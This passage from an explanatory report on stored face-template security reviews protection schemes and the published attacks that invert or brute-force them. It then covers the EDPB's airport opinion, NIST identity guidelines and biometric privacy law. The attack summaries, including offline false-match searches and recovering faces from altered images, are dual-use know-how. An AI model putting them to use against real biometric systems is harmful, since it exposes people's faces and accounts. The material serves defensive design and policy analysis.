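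*MLP-Hash* (Otroshi Shahreza, Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel, 2022) passes the embedding through several layers of a neural network with random weights. The user's key determines the weights, so the network needs no training. The stored template has a 1 for each output above the average and a 0 for the rest. Two templates match if they differ in few enough positions. MLP-Hash took 62 milliseconds per template and scored 0.010 for linkability.

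The effect on accuracy depended on the recogniser. On LFW, ArcFace had a TMR of 98.7% without protection, 98.9% with secret keys, and 95.5% when impostors used the victim's key. For FaceNet, the corresponding figures were 93.2%, 90.9% and 59.4%. A thief with both the template and the key could compute an accepted ArcFace embedding in 39% of cases at an FMR of one in 100, and in 9% at one in 1,000. Of the three older methods the paper also tested, the one that resisted inversion best, with a 1.4% inversion success rate, recognised only 89% of genuine ArcFace pairs on LFW.

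These inversion figures come from a general-purpose equation solver, which may be a weak attack. In *SlerpFace*, Zhong, Mi and colleagues (2024) instead trained an image generator on protected templates. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, attacks using the generated faces succeeded 74% of the time against PolyProtect and 28% against MLP-Hash, compared with 99% against unprotected templates.

SlerpFace, the paper's own method, divides the template into 49 groups of 16 numbers and rotates each group 90% of the way towards a random direction, which serves as the key. This leaves a tenth of the original angle between the group and the key. A thief who knows the key can undo the rotation by rotating the group away from the key until the angle is ten times as large, so SlerpFace also deletes half of the numbers in each group. Against SlerpFace, the image generator succeeded 0.10% of the time.

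The operator shares SlerpFace keys with every device that has to recognise people, so the method must remain safe when a thief knows them. Zhong and colleagues calculate that a solver needs about 3.6 attempts per group and must succeed in all 49 groups at once, which would take about 3.6⁴⁹, or roughly 10²⁷, attempts. But if the thief can tell when a single group is solved, they can attack the groups one by one, in about 3.6 × 49, or 176, attempts. A thief may also accept an approximate answer, since half of an embedding is often enough to rebuild a recognisable face.

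### Hiding a random code behind the face

Fuzzy commitment comes closest to storing a face like a password, and requires no key. It relies on an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings (codewords) that differ enough from one another that a computer can correct a few wrong bits in any of them. The simplest such code has two codewords, 000 and 111, and the computer corrects errors by majority vote.

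At enrolment, the system converts the embedding to bits, say 101, and picks a random codeword, say 111. It combines the two by writing a 1 wherever they differ, which gives 010. It stores this result and a hash of the codeword, and discards the rest.

At the next login, the customer's face gives 100, which differs from the enrolled value by one bit. Combining this with the stored 010 gives 110, which the code corrects to 111. The hash matches, and the customer gets in. A stranger whose face gives 010 ends up with 000, and the hash doesn't match. With only two codewords, a thief could try both, so real systems use codes with a huge number of codewords.

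The security of this scheme depends on how unpredictable faces are. According to *Decodability Attack against the Fuzzy Commitment Scheme with Public Feature Transforms* (2014), researchers who assume that features are evenly distributed severely overestimate the scheme's security.

Converting embeddings to bits and correcting errors can also make recognition much less accurate. Zhong and colleagues compared several methods, including IronMask, a face-specific method related to fuzzy commitment. The table shows the share of correct decisions on AgeDB, where guessing scores 50%, and the TMR on IJB-C.

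| Method | Who holds the secret | AgeDB | IJB-C, FMR 1 in 10,000 | Time per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 97.87% | 95.52% | – |
| Homomorphic encryption | Key holder | 97.81% | 95.47% | 22.4 ms |
| PolyProtect | User or separate store | 95.28% | 89.96% | 1.88 ms |
| MLP-Hash | User or separate store | 93.67% | Too slow to test | 131.76 ms |
| SlerpFace | Every recognising device | 95.70% | 92.25% | 0.17 ms |
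| IronMask | Nobody | 53.22% | Not applicable | 0.25 ms |

Only encryption left accuracy almost unchanged. PolyProtect did worse here than in its developers' own test, perhaps because impostors in that test had the wrong key and impostors here did not. The comparison comes from SlerpFace's developers, who had no incentive to find the best settings for the other methods.

### The limit set by false matches

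If a thief can check faces against a stolen template without anyone's help, the recogniser's own errors limit how secure the template can be. The thief collects pictures of strangers and tries them until the system would accept one. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an FMR of one in 10,000, a thief has about a 63% chance of success in 10,000 tries and a 95% chance in 30,000. Account lockouts don't limit the number of tries, because the thief works on their own computer. At the speeds in the table, 10,000 comparisons take two seconds for SlerpFace, 19 seconds for PolyProtect and 22 minutes for MLP-Hash.

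Keller, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2020), in *Fuzzy Commitments Offer Insufficient Protection to Biometric Templates Produced by Deep Learning*, carried out this attack on 300 people from the LFW dataset. For each person, they tried the faces of 5,449 others from the same dataset, with the recogniser set to a false match rate of one in 1,000. They found an accepted face for 289 of the 300 people (96.3%) with FaceNet, and for 96.0% and 75.0% with two other recognisers.

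The formula predicts 99.6%, but the real figure is lower because people are not equally easy to match. Some faces matched many strangers, much as some passwords are common, while a few matched nobody in the collection.

If a fuzzy commitment system accepts a stranger's face as the victim's, an attacker can recover the victim's whole template. The stranger's face leads to the right codeword, and combining that codeword with the stored string returns the victim's original bits exactly. Keller and colleagues trained a network to estimate the embedding from these bits, and used NbNet, the early inverter, to reconstruct the face from it. More than 78% of the reconstructed faces opened the victim's account at the same FMR. Amazon's recogniser matched 64.8% of them to the original photograph and 44.6% to another photograph of the same person.

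Other methods reveal less at once, but a thief who has the key can keep refining a stranger's face that the system has accepted. PolyProtect and SlerpFace return a similarity score for each comparison, which the thief can use to get closer to the victim's face. If a system returns only yes or no, the boundary search by Rahimi and colleagues should still work, since it applies to any protection that keeps recognition accurate.

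A stricter threshold helps only up to a point. At an FMR of one in a million, guessing a face is about as hard as guessing a six-digit PIN, which is very weak protection once a thief can guess offline. The thief does need many different faces, and a collection of 85,000 people, like the one used to train ArcFace, would open a given template only about 8% of the time. But in a leak of a million templates, that is still about 80,000 people, and face generators can supply more faces to try.

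Making each comparison slower, as websites do with password hashes, does little to stop a thief either. Guo and colleagues suggest that the computing time of encrypted comparison could hinder brute-force attacks, but they cite a figure of 2.83 milliseconds per pair, so 10,000 comparisons would take only 28 seconds. Encryption stops the search because a thief without the key can't read the results.

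As with attribute removal, a thief who already has the victim's photograph needs only one try. If the thief can test templates offline, they can use the photograph to confirm whether that person is in the database, even if nobody can turn the templates back into faces.

### Systems sold as privacy-preserving

Another group of methods, known as privacy-preserving face recognition, alters the picture before it reaches a server. Most of them split the picture into coarse and fine patterns, remove the coarse ones that people rely on to recognise a face, and shuffle or disturb the rest. The result looks like noise to a person, but a specially trained recogniser can still compute a useful embedding from it.

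Han and colleagues tested whether these embeddings are safer to store than ordinary ones. Their attack converts embeddings into input for an existing image generator, as the Arc2Face adapter does, but uses three layers instead of one. They rebuilt faces from the embeddings of 1,000 celebrity portraits and submitted them to four other recognisers set to a lenient FMR of one in 100.

The attack's average success rate was 84.4% against DCTDP, 83.9% against PartialFace, 83.1% against HFCF and 67.6% against MinusFace. It was 83.7% and 77.2% against two ordinary recognisers, so three of the four privacy systems offered no visible protection against this attack. Success also varied widely between the recognisers being fooled. Faces rebuilt from MinusFace embeddings fooled MobileFace, a small network for phones, 96.5% of the time, but GhostFaceNet only 44.5%.

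Han and colleagues then protected HFCF embeddings with three of the methods described above and trained their network on the result.

| What the attacker had | MobileFace | ElasticFace | GhostFaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFCF embedding | 98.3% | 90.7% | 66.5% | 76.9% |
| Protected with MLP-Hash | 82.1% | 54.7% | 56.5% | 71.6% |
| Protected with SlerpFace | 79.4% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 15.4% |
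| Protected with PolyProtect | 50.3% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| HFCF embedding, not translated | 7.5% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 11.4% |

The last row is a baseline that shows the results when the generator receives an embedding it can't interpret. For SlerpFace and PolyProtect, three of the four recognisers accepted only slightly more faces than in this baseline. MobileFace accepted far more, but it also accepted many faces from older attacks that the other three almost always rejected, so its results are a poor measure of likeness.

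The MLP-Hash test used the same key for everyone, which makes the method look weaker than it is. With a single key, MLP-Hash only adds another fixed network, which the attacker can learn to reverse from examples. The PolyProtect test was also unusually favourable to the attacker. Its templates had 508 numbers, which implies an overlap of 4 for a 512-number embedding, and PolyProtect's developers advise against that setting. Even so, PolyProtect resisted this attack better than the other two.

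### Learning to read the altered picture

*FaceLinkGen*, a 2026 study by Guo and colleagues, attacks the altered pictures themselves. The attack uses two copies of an ArcFace recogniser. One copy, the teacher, receives an original photograph, and the other, the student, receives the altered version. Training adjusts the student until it produces the same embedding as the teacher. The attacker can then give the student an altered picture of a stranger, get an ordinary embedding, and use Arc2Face to generate an image of the person's face.

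The attacker in this study is the company that runs the server, which can apply the protection to any picture but doesn't know its random settings. A thief who could run the same software would be in a similar position. The researchers trained on data from 30,000 people and tested on data from 2,000 others, using strict thresholds. They also trained the student model to predict sex and ethnicity.

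| System | Same photograph, Face++ | Same photograph, Amazon | Another photograph, Amazon | Sex | Ethnicity (seven groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinusFace | 98.0% | 99.4% | 78.4% | 92.5% | 65.0% |
| PartialFace | 99.4% | 99.6% | 89.0% | 93.5% | 68.6% |
| DecoyFace | 81.0% | 74.9% | 41.9% | 89.4% | 62.2% |
| No protection | – | – | 92.6% | 94.3% | 71.3% |

With PartialFace, the attacker did almost as well as with the original pictures. Predictions of sex and ethnicity were a few percentage points less accurate than from unprotected photographs, except with DecoyFace, where accuracy fell by five points for sex and nine for ethnicity. The average error in predicted age rose from 4.4 years to between 4.9 and 5.7.

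Unlike the other two, DecoyFace hides another person's face in the data, so that a network trained to restore the picture draws the wrong person. This worked against direct restoration, and Amazon never accepted the restored pictures, but the student still found the real identity in most cases. DecoyFace's code isn't public, so Guo and colleagues attacked their own reconstruction of it, which behaved much like the original in checks.

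The MinusFace and PartialFace papers reported that direct restoration failed against their systems. Guo and colleagues found that the restoring network had been poorly trained. After they added a normalisation step and changed the training procedure, its pictures passed Face++ and Amazon at least 99.8% of the time. Limiting access to the protection software may not help much, since pictures of about 2,000 people were enough to bring the attack on MinusFace close to full effectiveness.

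The same technique works on photographs that people alter before posting to stop search engines from recognising them. In a gallery of about 108,000 pictures, it ranked another photograph of the right person first in 48% to 90% of searches, depending on the method, compared with less than 4% without the technique.

### Hidden pictures and stolen keys

A fair objection to Han and colleagues' tests is that some of the systems were not designed to protect stored embeddings. Zhong and colleagues treat hiding the transmitted picture and protecting the stored template as separate problems, and Han and colleagues themselves note that most privacy-preserving systems don't protect embeddings directly. An operator who uses such a system still has to protect the embeddings it stores. The objection doesn't apply to *FaceLinkGen*, which recovers faces from the pictures that the systems were supposed to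 make unrecognisable.

Another objection is that the worst results for PolyProtect and MLP-Hash assume a stolen key. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel expect such a fully informed attacker to be extremely rare. Their expectation is reasonable if each customer's phone holds the key, because a thief who copied the bank's database would still have to steal the phones one by one. *FaceLinkGen* covers only systems without keys, and Guo and colleagues recommend secret keys or encryption as defences.

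Personal keys are much harder to keep apart from the templates when a system has to identify an unknown person. The system can't select the right key in advance, so it needs access to everyone's keys during the search. An intruder who takes over the computer running the search gets the keys along with the templates. SlerpFace's design allows this, while homomorphic encryption prevents it only if the key server is well separated from the rest of the system. In the BioStar 2 exposure, unencrypted passwords were in the same open database as the face data, which suggests that operators don't always maintain such a separation.

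## How should a system be designed so that a leak does less harm?

Encryption and personal keys no longer protect a stolen template once the thief also has the key. A designer therefore has to decide who holds the templates, who holds the keys, and how long to keep each.

### Four designs for an airport

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. In 2024 the French regulator asked it about airports that want to use facial recognition at security, baggage drop, boarding and lounges. The EDPB's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* examines four ways to store passengers' face templates.

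With phone storage, passengers enrol once and the airport keeps nothing afterwards. The phone stores the template and the passenger's name, and shows them at each checkpoint as a QR code that only the airport can decrypt. A terminal scans the code, photographs the passenger, compares the photo with the template and deletes the data. A code printed on paper also works.

With passenger-held keys, the airport stores the templates but encrypts each one with a different key, which only the passenger's phone stores. The QR code contains this key. The terminal fetches the passenger's template, decrypts it and compares it with the passenger's face.

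The other two designs don't require passengers to present a code, so the system has to search for them among everyone enrolled. An airport database keeps the templates for about 48 hours, while an airline's cloud storage may keep them for as long as the customer has an account. In both cases the company encrypts the templates but also holds the keys.

| Design | An intruder who copies the central storage gets | An intruder who controls the computers that compare faces gets |
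|---|---|---|
| Phone storage | No templates | Passengers who use those terminals during the intrusion |
| Passenger-held keys | Templates that nobody can read without each passenger's key | Passengers who use those terminals during the intrusion |
| Airport database | Unreadable templates, unless the airport's keys leak too | Everyone enrolled for about two days of flights, plus new arrivals |
| Airline cloud storage | Unreadable templates, unless the airline's keys leak too | Every enrolled customer |

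Storing templates on phones still leaves risks. The airport's software handles every face at enrolment, and a malicious update to its app could copy templates from many phones at once. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) therefore wants airports to disconnect the terminals from the network while they operate, and the app to contain no third-party code that collects data.

Passengers who store their own template could also replace it with an accomplice's. The airport can prevent this by digitally signing the template and having the terminal check the signature. Passport chips similarly hold a portrait signed by the issuing country. Signatures also prevent the template swaps that were possible at BioStar 2, unless the intruder has the signing key.

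### What the board decided

The EDPB concluded that phone storage and passenger-held keys could comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, if the airport adds suitable safeguards. It rejected the airport database and airline cloud storage. In its view, slightly faster checks do not justify the risk of a large leak when less intrusive designs can achieve much the same result.

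Deleting the templates after 48 hours was not enough to make the airport database acceptable to the board, partly because the operator could later extend that period. The board also questioned the proposal to store templates encrypted with keys held by passengers for a year after the last flight, because the French request gave no reason for keeping them that long.

The opinion doesn't cover border control, policing or airport staff, and it doesn't settle whether passengers' consent would be valid. The EDPB says airports should not check faces at checkpoints where nobody has to show an identity document today, because they would be collecting data they have not needed before.

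### How much does deletion help?

Suppose a system enrols *r* people a day and deletes each record after *T* days. If nobody enrols twice, an intruder who stays for *D* days can copy about

r × (T + D)

records. With 50,000 new passengers a day, a thief who copies everything in a single moment gets 100,000 records if the system keeps them for two days, and 18.25 million if it keeps them for a year. Early deletion makes this theft about 180 times smaller.

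Deleting records quickly helps much less against an intruder who stays in the system. The IDScan intruder had access for 151 days, according to the company's dates. In that time, an intruder could copy about 7.7 million records from the system with two-day storage and 25.8 million from the one with year-long storage, only 3.4 times as many. A company that deletes quickly therefore still has to detect intruders quickly. It also has to delete the copies in backups and temporary memory, as the EDPB points out.

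### Why companies keep scans

Many face checks could store only a yes or no. A bar that deletes a guest's picture after confirming they are old enough has no image to leak. But companies have reasons to keep pictures or templates.

One use for a searchable face database is detecting fraud. A man opened dozens of accounts at ABN AMRO using doctored selfies based on his own face, and a search for similar faces among earlier applicants might have exposed him sooner. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow such searches after a privacy risk assessment. They require that no more than one search in 1,000 wrongly report a match, and that a person review the result before the company turns anyone away.

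That limit is very hard to meet with a large gallery. With a million people, the recogniser would need a false match rate (FMR) of about one in a billion. At an FMR of one in a million, about 63% of searches would produce at least one false match.

Audits and disputes are another reason to keep the selfie. If a customer says that someone else opened an account, a bank that stored only a "yes" from the face match cannot check whether the software made a mistake. Rules against money laundering also generally require banks to keep identification records for years after an account closes, but a rule that requires a bank to record a document's number does not necessarily require it to keep the selfie.

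A company can often keep less data without giving up these uses. It could store the result and the document number, delete the pictures once the dispute period ends, and keep the templates, without names, on a separate system for duplicate searches. NIST requires identity services to publish how long they keep biometric data and how they delete it, but sets no maximum period. It recommends deletion on request, and a service that refuses must publish its reasons.

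### Proving an age without showing a licence

A digital credential can prove that someone is over 18 without revealing their name, birth date or face. In one common design, a licence office writes separate statements about the holder, such as the name, the birth date and "over 18". It adds a random number to each statement, hashes each pair, and signs the list of hashes.

At a shop, the customer's phone reveals only the statement "over 18", its random number and the signed list. The shop computes the hash, finds it in the list and checks the signature. It can't work out the other statements by hashing guesses, because it doesn't know their random numbers. If someone later breaks into the shop's systems, they find a record that a customer was over 18.

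This would have made the leaks of age-check documents at Discord much less harmful. It would help car rental companies less, because they need to know who has the car and whether that person may drive. A teenager could still borrow an older sibling's unlocked phone. Shops could recognise a returning customer by the signed list, unless the phone uses a new list each time.

NIST added wallets, the phone apps that hold such credentials, to its guidelines in the 2025 revision.

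### Designing for a face that everyone knows

Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) write in the login volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4) that biometric characteristics are not secrets. A login system should therefore keep criminals out even if every customer's portrait is public. The guidelines cover online access to US government services, and other organisations can adopt them voluntarily.

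NIST's guidelines allow a face check only together with a physical device, such as a phone that contains a secret key. NIST prefers the comparison to happen on the device, because attacks on a central system can affect more people. When a customer logs in to a bank, for example, the phone checks the customer's face and then uses the key to sign a random number sent by the bank. The bank stores only the matching public key, so a leak there exposes no faces, and the public key can check signatures but not create them.

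This protects later logins, but the bank still has to find out who the customer is when they open the account. NIST has separate rules for that step.

| | Logging in | Proving identity at enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | At most 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group | At most 1 in 10,000 overall, and at most 25% higher for any group |
| Genuine users rejected | Under 5% (recommended) | At most 1% |
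| Presentation attacks | Detector required; under 7% of attacks accepted (recommended) | Under 7% of attacks accepted in remote checks (required) |
| Injection attacks | Checks on the camera or device recommended, and required if the comparison is central | Checks for virtual cameras and emulators, and analysis of pictures for forgery (required) |

The limits for demographic groups are strict. One algorithm in Grother's talk falsely matched pairs of young West African men more than six times as often as the limits permit, although its nominal false match rate was well within them. NIST's test may be easier to pass, because it doesn't necessarily compare people of the same sex, age and region.

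The second factor is necessary because the 7% limit allows the whole system to accept up to 7% of attacks, a measure much like the IAPMR described earlier. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or 52%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a detector that catches a printed photo once will often catch it again. Even so, a thief with a good photograph is far more dangerous than a random stranger, who has about a 0.1% chance of getting in within ten attempts at an FMR of one in 10,000.

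Temoshok and colleagues also allow ten consecutive failures before the system must impose delays, provided its detector meets the standard. After 100 failures, the system must switch off face login. But they recommend resetting the count after a successful login, which is the weakness Bassit and colleagues pointed out.

The NIST guidelines set no maximum error rate for injection attacks, and NIST acknowledges that the available defences don't cover every case. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, added injection defences to its criteria in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, so organisations that want certification can now have these defences assessed. The guidelines do set a limit for document checks, but it is lenient, allowing automated systems to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents.

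### What the law protects

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. Article 9 prohibits using such data to identify people uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. This rule covers templates used for face recognition. It usually doesn't cover an ordinary photograph until someone processes it for recognition, but the photograph is still personal data, and the company holding it must keep it secure.

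Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers scans of face geometry but excludes photographs, although courts have allowed lawsuits over templates that companies computed from photographs. A company needs written consent to collect the data and must destroy it when it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 per violation if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation.

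Both laws give templates more protection than photographs, although photographs are generally more useful to a thief. A company that deletes its templates but keeps licence scans may therefore reduce its legal duties while barely reducing the harm a leak could do.

The EU may soon make phone storage easier to justify. In 2025, the European Commission proposed a new exception to Article 9 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. *Changes to GDPR Article 9* (Tsuiman, 2025), a letter from the identity verification company Veriff to an Estonian ministry, quotes the proposed text, which would allow companies to use biometric data to confirm a person's identity if that person has sole control of the data or of the means needed for the check. Under a draft described in Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the company must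 be technically unable to read the decrypted data, and the person must be able to delete it.

The EDPB and the EDPS (2026), which supervises the EU's own institutions, welcomed the exception. They stressed that even such checks must be necessary, according to Matheson's *EDPB EDPS publish opinion on Digital Omnibus proposal*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. They must still negotiate with the European Parliament, so the exception is not yet law.

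Airlines want the exception widened. *Digital Omnibus*, a presentation by Cairney and Jouannin for the airline association IATA, argues that passengers who have to present their data at every checkpoint will queue much as they do now. It proposes letting consenting passengers share their data once for the whole journey. It also reports that 70% of travellers would share biometric data for airport processes. That is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how those travellers would weigh the convenience against the risk of a leak.

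### Lost phones and necessary galleries

A customer who loses the phone holding their only key needs another way to get into the account. If the bank restores access after a remote selfie, a thief can claim to have lost the phone and try to fool the selfie check. A visit to a branch or a spare key stored elsewhere is safer, but less convenient.

Some people have no suitable phone. At an airport, they can carry a printed code instead, although they may lose it. Temoshok and colleagues require a login option without biometrics. For people who can't complete the usual identity check, such as some older, disabled or homeless people, NIST recommends trained staff who can assess other evidence. Staff cost more than software, and thieves may try to deceive them.

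Other tasks need a central gallery. A licence office that compares each applicant only with their own card can't discover that one person holds licences under two names, and police trying to identify an unknown suspect don't have the suspect's QR code. The gallery can still be small. A system that looks for missing people in a crowd has to store the faces of the missing, but it can delete everyone else's embedding immediately after the comparison.

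Eurosmart (2026), which represents the digital security industry, argues that the law should also permit identification if no single organisation can read the stored data. Encrypted comparison with a separate key server nearly meets this condition, and it would greatly reduce what a thief could take in one intrusion. But it would not limit what the operator can do with the system, which could still identify people in front of a camera even if nobody could read the gallery.
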